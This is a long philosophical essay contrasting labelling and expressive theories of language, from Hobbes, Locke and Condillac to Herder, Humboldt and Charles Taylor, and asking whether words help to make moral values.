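# Expressive and designative theories of language, and whether words help to make values

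## What is the difference between a word that labels and a word that expresses?

Designative and expressive theories of language give different accounts of how words get their meaning. On a designative theory, a word means the thing it stands for, which exists independently of the word. On an expressive theory, language makes things manifest and sometimes helps to bring them about. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor began drawing the contrast in this form in the 1970s. He traces designative theories to Thomas Hobbes and John Locke in seventeenth-century England, and expressive ones to Johann Gottfried Herder and other German writers of the late eighteenth century. Much of the interest in the contrast comes from ethics, where people argue about what is cruel or shameful using words they learned from one another. The question is whether those words report values that would exist anyway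 or help to make them.

### "Dog" and "sorry"

A woman walking on a country path sees an animal ahead and says "dog". The animal would have been there even if she had said nothing. A French speaker would have said *chien* and picked out the same animal. If the animal is a fox, she is wrong, and a closer look at it is enough to show that.

Suppose the same woman has broken a promise to a friend, and the two have barely spoken for a week. She says "sorry". In *Expressivism in Brandom and Taylor*, Nicholas Smith uses this word to illustrate Taylor's view, since just by saying it a person can open up a new social space. The friend can now accept the apology, turn it down, or tell her it comes too late. He could do none of this before she spoke, because there was no apology to respond to.

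Anyone who likes the labelling picture has a reply ready. The woman felt regret before she opened her mouth, "sorry" stands for that regret, and the friend softened because he found out about it. There is something in this, since an apology with no regret behind it is hollow. But suppose the friend had found out another way, from a neighbour who told him how bad she felt. He would have had the same information and would still have been waiting for her to apologise. What was missing was an act, and in the ordinary case people perform that act by saying the word. (Flowers left on the doorstep might do instead, which is a first hint that expression takes in more than speech.)

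The difference lies in how people use a word, and the same word can label or express. "Dog" is a warning when someone shouts it to a child by a gate, and an insult when someone says it of a man. "Sorry" can be a plain report, as when someone says that she was sorry to miss a concert.

### Labels, and the picture behind them

Taylor's *The Importance of Herder* (1995) describes the simplest form of the designative theory, in which words get their meaning because people use them to designate objects, and a word's meaning is what it designates. "Object" here covers ideas and feelings as well as things like dogs and rivers, so "pain" would stand for a sensation and "regret" for a state of mind. A designative theorist can therefore accept that people talk about their inner lives. The theory's key commitment is that the sensation or state of mind is what it is independently of the word, which people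 attach to it afterwards.

Taylor finds a larger picture of what language is for behind this account of single words. He calls a theory "enframing" if it explains language by purposes and mental states that could exist without it. For example, shepherds who need to protect their flock fear wild dogs and want to warn each other, and a shared call would help. One can describe the fear and the wish to warn without mentioning language, and then explain language as a useful tool. According to Taylor's *The Language Animal* (2016), such a theory requires only that the purposes can be described independently of language, even if they did not come first in history. Expressive theorists deny that this can explain language as a whole. On their view, language makes new purposes and meanings possible, so no description of human life that omits language could include everything language serves.

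Taylor often combines the two ideas under the name "designative-instrumental", but it helps to distinguish them. When a crew hauling on a rope chants "heave", the word labels nothing in particular; the crew use it to pull at the same moment. Yet it serves a purpose, moving the load, that they could have had without any language. So a person could reject the idea that every word is a label and still hold an enframing theory.

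### Making something manifest

Taylor's starting formula for the expressive view, as Smith quotes it, is that "an expression makes something manifest in an embodiment". A face is the easiest example. When a friend reads a letter and her face drops, you see that she is disappointed. Her disappointment is manifest, meaning that it can be seen, and her face is the embodiment.

Taylor explained "manifest" by contrasting it with inference, in a 1978 passage that Walker reproduces in *The Logic of Expressivity*. If I see your car outside your office, I can take it as a sign that you are in, but I could also go upstairs and see you directly. The friend's disappointment is different, because someone who watches her face fall is already seeing it as directly as another person can. Walker extends the point to character. A friend's personality appears in how she laughs or crosses a street, and it would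 be a muddle to want to see it apart from everything she does.

The formula seems to explain how people see each other's feelings better than it explains how they know their own. The friend can know that she is disappointed without seeing her own face. Faces can also mislead. When someone smiles politely at bad news, an observer has to infer what that person feels. These points limit what the example can show, but neither refutes the formula, since a polite smile would fool nobody if smiles did not usually show pleasure.

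Showing something also differs from making it. The letter caused the disappointment, and the face only showed it. Smith separates two things that people ordinarily mean by expression. It is something a person does, and it can bring about something new, as when a coach tells a skilled team to stop worrying about instructions and express themselves, and they produce a play that nobody had planned. He thinks that faces can do a little of the second too. A smile may not be enough to make anyone happy, but showing a feeling can change what the feeling is like. That seems right, but the expressive theorist needs something stronger than an influence on feeling, because coffee can also change how a person feels without being part of what happiness is.

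### The constitutive claim

The stronger, constitutive claim is that the words people use for a feeling, concern, relation or standard partly make it what it is, rather than only causing or reporting it. As a rough parallel, a striker's kick causes a football to cross the line, but the rules of the game make the crossing a goal. If the claim is right, certain words work more like the rules than the kick. They only partly make a feeling what it is, because it also depends on the body and on its history.

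Smith finds the claim in three places in Taylor's writing, and it is least controversial when applied to social relations. Keding and Bohmann (2017), in *Introduction to the Book Symposium on The Language Animal by Charles Taylor*, describe Taylor's examples of "footings", his word for the terms on which people stand with each other. A registrar who pronounces two people husband and wife makes them so. An older man who gives advice in a certain tone, to a younger one who accepts it in kind, sets up an "avuncular" relation that neither needs to name. A defender of the designative theory can accept the marriage example fairly easily, by calling it a convention that people have agreed to attach to a form of words.

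The claim that words help to make what they express is harder to accept for emotions and moral standards, and some people reject it. On Taylor's view, the content of some emotions depends on the words a person finds for them. He says something similar of moral standards, whose power to convince and move people depends on how they are worded. In an interview with the philosopher Nigel DeSouza, he gave the example of a sense that all human beings are owed respect, which becomes clearer when people state it as a doctrine of human rights. Someone could accept this and still think that the respect was owed all along and the doctrine only described it better.

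Taylor calls what happens in such cases "articulation", which means putting a vague or unformulated concern or feeling into words. Imagine a man who comes out of a meeting unsettled. He tells himself that he is angry, but the word does not fit. Then he thinks of "indignation", which does fit, because a colleague took credit for a junior's work and the injustice bothers him. His feeling now has an object and a reason, and it may move him to do something, such as speak up for the junior. Smith uses the same two words to make the point that such a choice can be right or wrong. The man would have been wrong to choose "envy" just because it sounded better. But he does not seem to have had a fully formed feeling to check the word against, as the walker had the animal. Taylor accepts both points. In a sentence that Keding and Bohmann quote, he calls discovery and invention "two sides of the same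 coin". Whether one act can be both is one of the hardest questions in the theory, and a sceptic will say that the man simply took a while to notice what he had felt from the start.

In such cases people often articulate what Taylor calls human meanings, the significance things have for people, such as being shameful, noble or sacred. A surveyor can measure a plot of ground to the centimetre without learning that it is a burial place and that walking across it would be an outrage. Its sacredness belongs to a way of life in which people bury their dead, visit them and speak of them in certain terms, and further measurement would not reveal it. The constitutive claim fits meanings of this kind best.

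Taylor still accepts that some words label. Stalmaszczyk (2019), in *Charles Taylor's Critical Philosophy of Language*, describes Taylor's distinction between two ways language opens up possibilities. In the "accessive" way, it lets people attend reflectively to what was already there. In the "existential" way, it opens them to new human meanings. Labels such as "dog" fit the accessive way. Keding and Bohmann likewise report that Taylor keeps a place for designative language in science, in legal proceedings and wherever something depends on unambiguous information. He objects to treating designative language as the whole of language.

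### Where the distinction comes from

Taylor divides the main figures in the history of the debate into two groups of three. Hobbes, Locke and the French philosopher Étienne Bonnot de Condillac make up "HLC", and Johann Georg Hamann, Herder and Wilhelm von Humboldt make up "HHH". The six did not think of themselves as belonging to two sides. The grouping is useful for distinguishing the positions but less reliable about who held them, particularly when Taylor extends it to the twentieth century. Stalmaszczyk, a linguist, objects that Taylor seems to place Noam Chomsky beside philosophers who took their approach to meaning from the German logician Gottlob Frege, although Chomsky puts syntax first and rejects Frege's semantics.

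Taylor adapted the term "expressivism" from the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin, who published an essay on Herder in 1965 and reissued it, slightly expanded, in *Vico and Herder* (1976). Reviewing that book in *Sensibility, Self-Understanding, and Self-Redemption*, Barnard lists the "cardinal ideas" that Berlin found in Herder: populism, expressionism and pluralism. Taylor told DeSouza (2018) that he came to Herder by pure accident, when A. J. Ayer asked him to write a book on Hegel and he started reading around Hegel's background. He took over Berlin's idea but changed "expressionism" to "expressivism" to avoid confusion with the German artistic movement.

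In *Hegel* (1975) the idea was mainly about persons, who realise themselves in what they express. Taylor applied it to language in a 1978 lecture, which he published in 1985 as *Language and human nature*. The same volume contains *Theories of meaning*, first published in a journal in 1980. In the 1985 volume he drew the contrast by whether one relates a sentence to the objects it is about or to the thought it expresses. By 1995 he was writing of enframing and constitutive theories, and *The Language Animal* keeps those terms. The subject also became much broader. The 1985 formulation concerns what a sentence means, while the later one concerns what human beings could want, feel or be to one another without language.

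"Expressivism" also has other, largely unrelated uses. In moral philosophy, metaethical expressivism is the view that moral judgements express attitudes such as approval and do not describe moral facts; Taylor rejects it. The American philosopher Robert Brandom uses the word for a programme that explains meaning by what people do when they think and speak. "Expressive" can also mean simply that language carries feeling. Inkpin (2024) examines this sense in *Merleau-Ponty, Taylor, and the expressiveness of language*.

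### Two open questions

It is unsettled whether value words are a special case. Taylor told DeSouza that with "That's a red house" there is no gap between the words and the idea. With a moral ideal there is a gap, because people get clearer about the ideal as they put it into words and act on it, and they never reach a final version. He also asked whether translating "honour" into Arabic is really the same task as translating "horse". These remarks suggest that value words differ in kind from descriptive words. But as Keding and Bohmann point out, Taylor also holds that description depends on the other uses of language. If so, "horse" depends on expression too, and it may differ from "honour" only in degree.

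The other question is what a learner that has mostly text can find out about values. A historian of a vanished culture and a language model, a computer program trained on very large amounts of writing, are both in roughly that position. If value words are labels, the learner must work out from their use what they label. If the words help to make the values, part of what the learner is looking for is in the text itself. On Taylor's account, though, expression also includes faces, voices and conduct, most of which is never written down. His own example was Socrates' saying that the unexamined life is not worth living. He told DeSouza that the sentence alone leaves you wondering what it means, and that the answer is what happens in the dialogues, where we see Socrates at work. But Plato's dialogues are also texts, and readers who never met Socrates still get some idea from them of what an examined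 life would be. It is much less clear how much of that idea comes from the page and how much from arguments they have had face to face.

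## How do words get their meaning on the labelling view?

People forget their thoughts and cannot see other people's. Hobbes, Locke and Condillac explained language as a remedy for both problems. In their account, a word stands for a thing or an idea, so a person can use it to recall the idea later or convey it to someone else. All three also gave words a larger role than this, and Locke came close to saying that some moral ideas would not hold together without them.

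### Marks, signs and sums

In *Of Speech*, chapter 4 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes (1651) gives names two main uses. A name is a "mark" when a person uses it to recall a thought of his own, and a "sign" when he uses it to let others know what he thinks, wants or fears. He illustrates the first use with triangles. A man with no language could find that the three angles of one triangle equal two right angles, but he would have to start again with a triangle of a different shape. A man who has the word "triangle" can notice that the result depends only on the straight sides and the three angles, which are his whole reason for using the name, and conclude that it holds for every triangle. Similarly, Hobbes says, someone who never learned the number words in order could nod at every stroke of a clock and still not know the hour.

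On this view, labels help people think. Each triangle is a single thing, and only the name "triangle" covers them all. Truth is also a property of speech. "A man is a living creature" is true because the name "living creature" covers everything that "man" does. Like one wrong figure in a long sum, a careless definition therefore spoils any reasoning based on it.

Hobbes also thought that without speech people would have had no more society, contract or peace than lions, bears and wolves have. This gives labels a large role, but he explains it by the help people can give one another once they make their wishes known, so his theory is still what Taylor calls an enframing one.

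### One man's wisdom, another man's fear

Hobbes had more trouble with value words. In chapter 6 of *Leviathan*, he says that a man calls "good" whatever he desires and "evil" whatever he hates, and that nothing is good "simply and absolutely". The names of virtues and vices also vary with the speaker, since one man calls "wisdom" what another calls "fear".

Suppose two people watch a third back away from a fight and use different words for his motive. According to Duncan (2016), in *Hobbes on the Signification of Moral Language*, each word has a double signification. It signifies both the motive and something about the speaker, who may be cautious or bold. Only the motive bears on whether the sentence is true. Hobbes had earlier treated "aristocracy" and "oligarchy" in the same way, as names for the same rulers used by people who like them and people who do not. Double signification does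 harm mainly because people of different tempers apply the words to different cases, and one person may apply them differently from one day to the next. Hobbes concluded that nobody should rest an argument on such names. He thought metaphors less dangerous because they are openly unsteady.

His remedy was for the sovereign to settle how people should use the words, or for the disputants to choose a judge and abide by the answer. Duncan thinks this can only be a practical fix, because the sovereign would have to rule in words, and those would need interpreting too.

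Hobbes's account of emotions is harder for an expressive theorist to answer. He defines indignation as anger at a great hurt to someone else, when we believe the person who did it was doing wrong. The man who came out of a meeting unsettled and then found the word "indignation" was already angry and already believed his colleague had wronged the junior. On Hobbes's definition, he needed nothing more to be indignant, and the word simply named this combination of anger and belief. This is a good reply, although it assumes that the man could have had the notion of a wrong without language. Hobbes himself makes that doubtful, since he treats "just" as short for "he that in his actions observeth the laws of his country".

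### Gold and the idea of gold

In Book III of *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1689), which is about words, Locke claims that a word primarily stands only for an idea in the mind of the person who uses it. He says the connection between sound and idea is arbitrary, since otherwise everyone would speak the same language. A child who has noticed only the colour of gold uses "gold" for that colour, and so calls the same colour in a peacock's tail "gold" too. A more observant person's idea of gold also includes great weight, and other people add that it melts or can be hammered flat. They all use the same word, but each means his own idea by it. Locke argues that nobody can make a word the sign of something he has no idea of, because it would then be a sign of nothing.

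This makes it hard to see how people understand each other. Locke answers that speakers also silently refer their words to the ideas in other people's minds and to the things themselves. They assume that all of these match, and seldom check. Common use keeps them roughly matched, and no individual can overrule it. Locke remarks that even the emperor Augustus admitted he could not make a new Latin word.

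Locke also holds that words alone cannot teach simple ideas. He tells of a blind man who had studied colours through books and friends, and who announced one day that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. No definition could have helped him, because scarlet is a simple idea and people get simple ideas only through the senses. Words can teach a complex idea to someone who already has the ideas that make it up. A blind man can learn what a statue is from a description, since he already knows shapes by touch, and a reader can learn what parricide is from a book if she already has the ideas of killing and of a parent.

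### The knot

Parricide is one of Locke's "mixed modes", complex ideas that the mind makes by choosing several ideas and tying them together with a name, without copying anything in nature. The parts of the idea of a horse, by contrast, occur together in horses whether or not anyone names them. Nothing in nature joins killing to the idea of a father more closely than to that of a son or a neighbour, yet only the killing of a parent became a distinct kind of act. Likewise, the idea of murder covers killing a man but not killing a sheep. English even had a special word, "stabbing", for killings in which the point of the weapon went in first, while other countries did not distinguish these from other killings. People could also have formed the idea of sacrilege, argued about it and passed laws against it before anyone had committed it.

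Locke thought that people make these combinations to name what they have occasion to talk about, so the stock of names varies with a country's customs. The Romans had *versura*, for taking out a new loan to pay off an old one, and the Jews had *corban*, for something vowed to God. Neither word had an exact match in other languages, and Locke expected most moral words to match poorly too. Parricide got its own name, he thought, because people judged it more heinous than other killings and punished it differently.

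The name then holds the parts of the idea together, which nature does not do. Only the mind joined them, so without a name they would separate again, and Locke calls it "the knot that ties them fast together". His example is *triumphus*, the Roman word for a victorious general's procession. Without the word, there might have been descriptions of what happened that day, but nobody would have thought of it all as one thing. He adds that people usually learn such names before they have the ideas, and that hardly one person in a thousand forms the idea of glory or ambition before hearing the word. He allows that the idea came first when languages began, and that it still does when someone coins a new term.

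This gives words a part in moral ideas some eighty years before Herder's treatise on the origin of language, and it only partly fits Taylor's picture of Locke. Stalmaszczyk lists atomism (building thought up from separate pieces) and voluntarism (stressing the speaker's free choice) among the features Taylor finds in Hobbes, Locke and Condillac. Mixed modes clearly show both. They fit less well with the idea that what a word stands for exists independently of the word. Whoever first put together the idea of parricide had it before its name, but everyone since has learned the two together.

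Even so, Locke stops short of the constitutive claim. Michael Forster, reviewing *The Language Animal* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, distinguishes two senses of "constitutive": language might make it possible to think about something, or it might also help to make the thing itself. Locke grants much of the first for mixed modes, and he says outright that people make these kinds. But in his account, people wanted a word for the killing of fathers because it already seemed especially heinous. The word set the boundaries of a kind of act but did not make the act wrong. A follower of Taylor could object that people found the act heinous as an offence against everything a son owes his father, and that it is not obvious anyone could feel this without some way of talking about what sons owe. Locke takes the heinousness for granted in his chapter on mixed modes.

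### Two children in the desert

Condillac presented himself as completing Locke's work, and the title page of the 1756 English translation, *An essay on the origin of human knowledge*, calls the book a supplement to Locke's. In his *Essai sur l'origine des connaissances humaines* (1746), Condillac complains that Locke saw the need for names but missed the reason for it. Locke thought that mixed modes need a name because nature does not hold them together, which suggests that the idea of a horse or of gold does not need one. Condillac held that people need signs for these ideas too, and for any kind of reflection. According to Aarsleff's *Introduction* (2012) to a modern translation, the whole argument depends on two notions. One is that people gain control over their ideas by connecting them with signs, and the other is the "language of action", made up of cries and gestures.

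To show how signs could have begun, Condillac imagines a boy and a girl who "had gotten lost in the desert" some time after the biblical Flood, before they knew any sign (*The origin and progress of language*, trans. Aarsleff, 2001). While they live apart, each has perceptions and brief memories. When one of them is hungry, the child remembers a tree loaded with fruit, but the next time the child remembers something else. Neither child can recall the tree at will.

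Then they come to live together. One of them wants something out of reach, cries out, and strains towards it with head and arms. The other looks at the same thing, is pained by the first one's suffering, and tries to help. Condillac insists that both act by instinct, without planning. After many such episodes they connect each cry with the feeling behind it, and as the cries become more familiar, they can more easily recall them at will. The decisive step comes when one of them passes a place where he was once frightened and, to warn the other away, deliberately imitates the cries and movements of fear that he first made involuntarily.

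The two model new sounds on the cries and repeat them while pointing at things, until the sounds become names. Condillac calls these "instituted" signs, because people set them up. He distinguishes them from natural signs, such as cries, and from accidental signs, which circumstances happen to link with an idea. Progress is slow because the pair's tongues are stiff. Their baby, whose tongue is supple, wants something badly and says a new word by chance. The parents guess what the baby wants, hand it over, and struggle to repeat the sound. Speech takes several generations to prevail over gesture. Throughout this process, signs and thinking improve each other. Condillac compares this to algebra. People managed to invent its notation without already having it, but they needed it to bring mathematics to its later state.

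Condillac also cited a real case as proof that lasting memory needs signs. In 1694 people found a boy of about ten living among bears in the forests between Lithuania and Russia. He had no language, and once he had slowly learned to speak, he could recall nothing of his earlier life. The case is weak evidence, because the boy had gone without nearly everything else that a human upbringing provides.

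The imagined story is more persuasive because most of its steps use only what the earlier ones supplied, but the warning is doubtful. According to Taylor, Herder objected that the children must already understand what it is for a sound to stand for something. A commentary in Anthropoetics adds that if habit could turn cries into signs, it should have done the same for animals. If the story works, it is an enframing account in one respect, since it starts from hunger, fear and pity, which need no language. But Condillac also thought that people can reflect, and command their own memories, only by using signs, so on that point he is closer to Herder than Taylor's grouping suggests.

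### After Frege

The weak point of Locke's account is that it makes meanings private. If "gold" means the speaker's own idea, and nobody can look into anyone else's mind, two people can never be sure whether they disagree about gold or are talking about different things. In the late nineteenth century, Frege rejected private ideas as the meanings of words. He also treated sentences as more basic than words, because "that is a dog" is true or false but "dog" by itself is neither. On his view, a word's meaning is what it contributes to such sentences. This helps with words such as "not" and "if", which do not seem to stand for anything. He also separated a word's reference, the thing it picks out, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. Forster's example is the Greek "Helios" and the English "sun", which refer to the same object, although the Greek concept was of a divine person who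 acts with a purpose.

In the second half of the twentieth century, the American philosopher Donald Davidson explained meaning through truth, without requiring an idea to pass from one mind to another. Roughly, to understand "the dog is asleep" is to know the conditions under which it is true, and a theory of a language should let us work out those conditions for every sentence from its parts. He imagined an interpreter without a dictionary who has to understand a stranger by noticing which sentences the stranger accepts in which surroundings.

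Taylor acknowledges most of these changes, but he thinks that Frege's successors, like the older theorists, still treat description as the core of language and value language mainly as a tool for getting reliable knowledge. He allows that Davidson may be right about part of language, but argues that such a theory leaves out metaphor and the words that carry moral and social meanings. In the case of the apology, a Davidsonian can say that "I am sorry" is true if the speaker feels regret, but that does not explain why the friend was waiting to hear it.

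Forster agrees that the two similarities are real and counts spotting them among the main achievements of Taylor's book, but he thinks Taylor has forced the theories he dislikes into "one Procrustean bed". Hobbes, Locke and Condillac took as their central thesis that meanings are ideas in the mind, which Frege emphatically rejected. A central idea of Herder's side is that there can be no thought without language, yet Davidson held this without reservation and Frege held it more equivocally. Condillac also fits the scheme badly, since Forster places him near the start of a line of writers who thought figurative speech fundamental.

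Forster seems to be right about this. Whether thought depends on language is a different question from whether language is mainly for describing things. Locke and Davidson both put description at the centre, but Davidson held that thought depends on language and Locke did not, and that is the question that defines an enframing theory. So an argument that defeats Locke's private ideas, or Condillac's wordless children, does not count against Davidson. Against him Taylor needs his other claim, that people could not describe anything unless they also used language in other ways, and he has to defend it separately.

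### Rings, dictionaries and peacocks

The designative theory is strongest when explaining how people with different ideas can talk about the same thing. A child who knows only that gold is yellow and a jeweller who knows how it melts can discuss the same ring, because the word "gold" refers to the metal. This explanation works better if words stand for things than if they stand for ideas. Hobbes seems to have been drawn to both versions. Duncan notes that Hobbes said names signify conceptions, but elsewhere nearly always wrote as though they signify the things named.

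The theory also explains why some words are easier to translate than others. "Horse" and "iron" are easy because nature supplies the pattern and speakers everywhere can point to it. *Corban* is hard because only one people had put those ideas together. But a translator can still list the ideas it combines, as the gloss above does in four words. An untranslatable word is therefore not, by itself, evidence against the designative theory, and Locke used such words to support his version of it. An expressive theorist has to show that the list leaves something out.

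When someone misapplies a word like "dog", a closer look can correct the error. The child who calls a peacock's tail gold is an awkward case for Locke, since the word does stand for the child's own idea, but anyone who thinks that "gold" names the metal can correct him by showing him some. Mixed modes offer nothing comparable to show, and Locke says that nobody would search among existing things to find out whether his idea of adultery was right. A speaker can check it only against the way other people use the word, which is enough as long as they agree. The two people who watched a man back away from a fight disagree, though they may have seen exactly the same thing. Another look at him might not tell them whether to call it wisdom or fear, and Hobbes could only send them to a judge.

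## What did Herder and the Romantics object to, and what did they propose?

In 1769 the Berlin Academy of Sciences offered a prize for the best essay on whether human beings, left to their natural abilities, could have invented language, and if so, how. Herder won with his *Treatise on the Origin of Language* (*Abhandlung über den Ursprung der Sprache*, 1772). He argued against both the theologian Johann Peter Süßmilch, who held that God had given people language, and Condillac, who derived it from natural cries. Herder agreed with Condillac that language had a human origin, but thought that Condillac's account explained nothing.

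### Words before there were words

The treatise begins by accepting much of Condillac's account. People in pain cry out as animals do, even when alone. Herder's example is Philoctetes, the wounded Greek hero whose companions left him on an island. Such cries follow a law of nature, and other creatures feel them. But nearly all animals voice their feelings, and none has begun to develop human language by doing so. Herder says that a cry, however refined, will not become a word until someone understands enough to use it on purpose.

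Herder then goes through Condillac's story of the two children in the desert almost paragraph by paragraph. The children know no signs when they meet, yet they start dealing with each other at once, and they are supposed to learn which thoughts go with which cries only through these dealings. Herder keeps repeating that he understands none of it. He gives up when Condillac explains that people agreed on what the first words meant by speaking them in circumstances where everyone was bound to connect them with the same ideas. Herder concludes that this account explains how words arose by assuming that they already existed.

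Taylor puts the objection more calmly, saying that Condillac explains how the children come by particular words but takes it for granted that they know what it is for a sound to stand for something. If one of them points at a fruit and makes a noise, anyone who already speaks a language will take the noise for a name, but a creature without language might hear it as part of the effort of reaching, or as a sign of distress. Learning to hear it as a name is the step from having no language to having one, so an account of the origin of language has to explain it.

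Condillac could reply that the children take this step gradually, as their signs and their thinking improve each other. The charge of circularity is decisive only if grasping that a sound stands for something is all-or-nothing. But Condillac needs to describe what partly grasping it would be like, and he never does. Historians disagree about how much Herder's theory departs from Condillac's. Tani (2024) reports in *Espressione, rappresentazione, giudizio* that Aarsleff considers Herder's treatise wholly dependent on Condillac, while Lia Formigari thinks such readings underrate Herder's originality. Tani adds that Herder had been much more sympathetic to Condillac a few years earlier.

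Herder used a similar argument against Süßmilch, who had claimed that God must have taught people language. Süßmilch reasoned that people need language in order to reason, and would have needed reason to invent language. Herder replied that a pupil would already need reason to understand God's first word as a word, rather than just repeat it like a parrot. If reason requires language, as Süßmilch held, that pupil would already have had language. Herder proposed instead that reason and language began together.

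### The sheep that bleats

Herder begins his explanation of the origin of language with what people lack. A bee builds its cells with great skill but can do almost nothing else. Herder thought that, in general, the keener an animal's senses and the surer its instincts, the narrower the sphere it lives in. Human beings have blunter senses, a whole world to deal with, and hardly any instincts at birth. In place of instinct they have *Besonnenheit*, translated as "reflection" or "awareness". Herder meant that all of a person's powers work differently because no instinct pulls them towards a single point, not that people have an extra faculty added to the animal ones. A person can therefore stand back from what is in front of him, and can know that he is perceiving or wanting something. Even a baby has the beginnings of this awareness.

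Michael Forster, whose review of Taylor raised several objections to Taylor's history, translated the treatise for Herder's *Philosophical Writings* (2002). Its most famous passage compares how animals and a man respond to a passing lamb. A hungry wolf would already be tasting it, a ram in heat would notice only a mate, and most other animals would let it pass. A man who wants to get to know the lamb is free to look at it. He finds it white, soft and woolly, and is searching for a feature to know it by when it bleats. When the lamb comes back, he searches again, hears the bleat and recognises it: "Aha! You are the bleating one!"

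Herder says that the man now has a word, even if he never tries to utter it. To tell two things apart, one needs a mark that belongs to one of them and not the other, and Herder calls this mark an inner word. On this view, even the simplest judgement involves language, so a man who had been mute all his life would have language in his soul, as would someone living alone in a forest. Herder was not troubled by the children found living among bears. He compares them to a plant under a stone, which grows crooked but is still a plant that grows upwards. The children learned to speak once they were back among people, which no bear has ever done.

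In a later passage of the *Treatise on the Origin of Language*, Herder explains why the man picks out the sheep's bleating rather than its wool. Colours and shapes run together in one large picture, and touch is fuller but more confused, whereas a sound stands out. The first names would therefore have been names for noises, with the tree as "the rustler" and the spring as "the trickler". Names for silent things are harder to explain. Herder suggests that all the senses meet in a single feeling creature, so a colour can call up a sound, much as it does for people who cannot help associating the two.

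Herder's scene of the man and the sheep may not show what he wanted. A sheepdog can also recognise sheep by their bleating. Herder would answer that the dog only reacts, while the man picks out the bleating as the mark of a sheep. If so, the picking out is what matters, and it is unclear what calling its result a word adds. Forster makes much the same complaint in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, where he calls the treatise's claim that thought depends on language "merely verbal". One could accept that claim and still believe, as Locke did, that thought comes before speech. The scene even looks like labelling, since it contains one man, one animal and one sound that stands for the animal.

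### The right word

According to Taylor, when the man recognises the sheep as the bleating one, he has some sense that this is the right thing to call it, and this sense is harder to fit into a labelling theory. Taylor takes *Besonnenheit* to be this sensitivity to whether a word is right, and he thinks an animal trained to respond to a signal does not have it.

If a trainer teaches a pigeon to peck a green key for grain, pecking that key is right in the sense that it gets the pigeon fed. If the trainer rewires the box, pecking the red key becomes right. A man who looks over a gate and says "sheep" when the animal is a goat is wrong even if someone paid him to say it, so his mistake is not a failure to get something he wanted. Saying that he failed at the task of describing the animal correctly doesn't explain the mistake, because that task already involves the idea of a correct description.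 Taylor calls the rightness of a correct description irreducible, because nobody can explain it by a purpose that has nothing to do with language.

It follows that an observer cannot tell whether a creature has language just by recording which sounds it makes in front of which objects. The creature must itself understand what makes a word right. Taylor says that a being that made a sound whenever it met a certain object, but could not say why, would only be responding to a signal. That seems too strict. A two-year-old who says "dog" cannot say why either, but she may protest when her father calls the cat a dog, which is good evidence that she cares about the right word. In his review, Forster doubts that only people have this sense, and cites Irene Pepperberg's research as evidence that even parrots do more than mimic sounds. If he is right, words still differ from signals, but some animals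 may use words too.

Taylor derives a kind of holism, the view that words have meaning only together, from the idea of rightness. "Sheep" is the right word for the animal behind the gate partly because "goat" and "dog" are wrong. If the man had a single word and used it whenever anything moved, it would be hard to say what would count as using it wrongly. The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure pointed out that French *mouton* covers both the animal and its meat, whereas "sheep" covers only the animal because English has a second word, "mutton", for the meat. Taylor goes further, saying that a word has meaning only within a whole vocabulary and the practices of the people who use it, and that nobody could build up a language one word at a time.

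Herder's treatise does not contain this holism, and at one point he suggests the opposite by asking what the whole of human language is but "a collection of such words". Forster concludes that in 1772 Herder still thought of language as a collection of separate items. Herder did not treat every use of language as presupposing a grammar until his *Ideas for the Philosophy of History of Humanity* (1784–91). So the holism is Taylor's reading of the scene with the sheep, informed by what Herder and others wrote later.

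The argument from rightness supports only a limited holism. For "sheep" to be right, there must be some other word that would have been wrong, such as "goat", but the speaker doesn't need unrelated words like "parliament". A child with a dozen words could meet this condition, which also makes it easier to see how anyone learns to speak. If the meaning of each word depended on every other word, two people with slightly different vocabularies would never mean quite the same thing. According to Forster's review, Davidson ended up in this position, denying that speakers share stable meanings at all, and Taylor shows no sign of having noticed the danger.

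### Hamann and Humboldt

Hamann, a friend of Herder's from Königsberg, wrote in dense, allusive fragments. He called poetry the mother tongue of the human race and held that reason cannot be separated from language. He was a devout Christian who heard God speaking in nature and scripture, and he thought Herder's treatise had made the origin of language too purely human. Berlin and others credited Hamann with the idea that thought depends on language and supposed that Herder got it from him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Johann Gottfried von Herder*, also by Forster, argues that Herder held the view by the mid-1760s and that Hamann adopted it later, under his influence.

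In 1820 Humboldt, a Prussian statesman who studied languages from Basque to Javanese, spoke to the academy that had awarded Herder's prize. According to *New perspectives on an old academic question*, he effectively ended the search for a first origin of language, since no evidence reaches back that far, and turned to the source of language that is always present. He also stated the holism that Herder's treatise lacks, holding that a person must already have the language as a connected whole to understand even one word as a word and not as a mere prompt.

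Humboldt's best-known remark is that language is an activity (*energeia*) and not a product (*ergon*). It comes from the introduction to his study of Kawi, the old literary language of Java, which appeared in 1836, a year after his death. Humboldt thought of a language's stock of words as a record of what speakers have been doing, whereas the labelling view makes it natural to think of the language as the stock itself, which people have made and can now use. A dictionary lists the uses of "cold" that have caught on, but somebody once had to be the first to call a person cold, and the listener had to work out what this meant without a dictionary entry. Speakers keep using words in new ways, and this changes the language.

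Humboldt also held that languages differ in the views of the world they express, not only in their sounds. His example was Sanskrit, which has words for the elephant that mean "the one that drinks twice", "the one with two teeth" and "the one with a hand". In Frege's later terms, these words have the same reference but different senses. Humboldt wrote that each people's language draws a circle around that people, and that a person can leave the circle only by stepping into the circle of another language.

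The elephant example shows how individual words present things better than it shows how whole languages do. All of these words belong to Sanskrit, so a single language can present an elephant in several ways, and an English speaker needs only a short gloss to understand each one. Humboldt was also thinking of grammar and the way a language builds its words, but he did not think that anyone was trapped in their own language. Taylor accepts only part of the idea. According to Forster's review, he finds it implausible for everyday descriptive words, such as colour words, and most convincing for moral and social meanings.

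### The unfinished tune

Herder believed that poetry was older than prose. He thought the first vocabulary, made from the sounds of things and people's feelings about them, was already a collection of the elements of poetry. The German Romantics of the 1790s, such as Novalis and the brothers August Wilhelm and Friedrich Schlegel, saw art as more than an early stage of language. They thought that making a work of art showed most clearly what expression is.

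A composer stuck on a slow movement has a sense of what she wants but could not hum it. She tries a rising phrase, which is wrong, and then a falling one, which is closer. After a week she has a tune and feels that it is what she was after. She could tell from the first day that certain phrases were wrong, so she was not simply trying out notes until she liked some, but neither was she copying down a finished tune from her head. On the Romantic view, what she had to express was only partly formed at the start, and her work on the tune completed it and made it definite.

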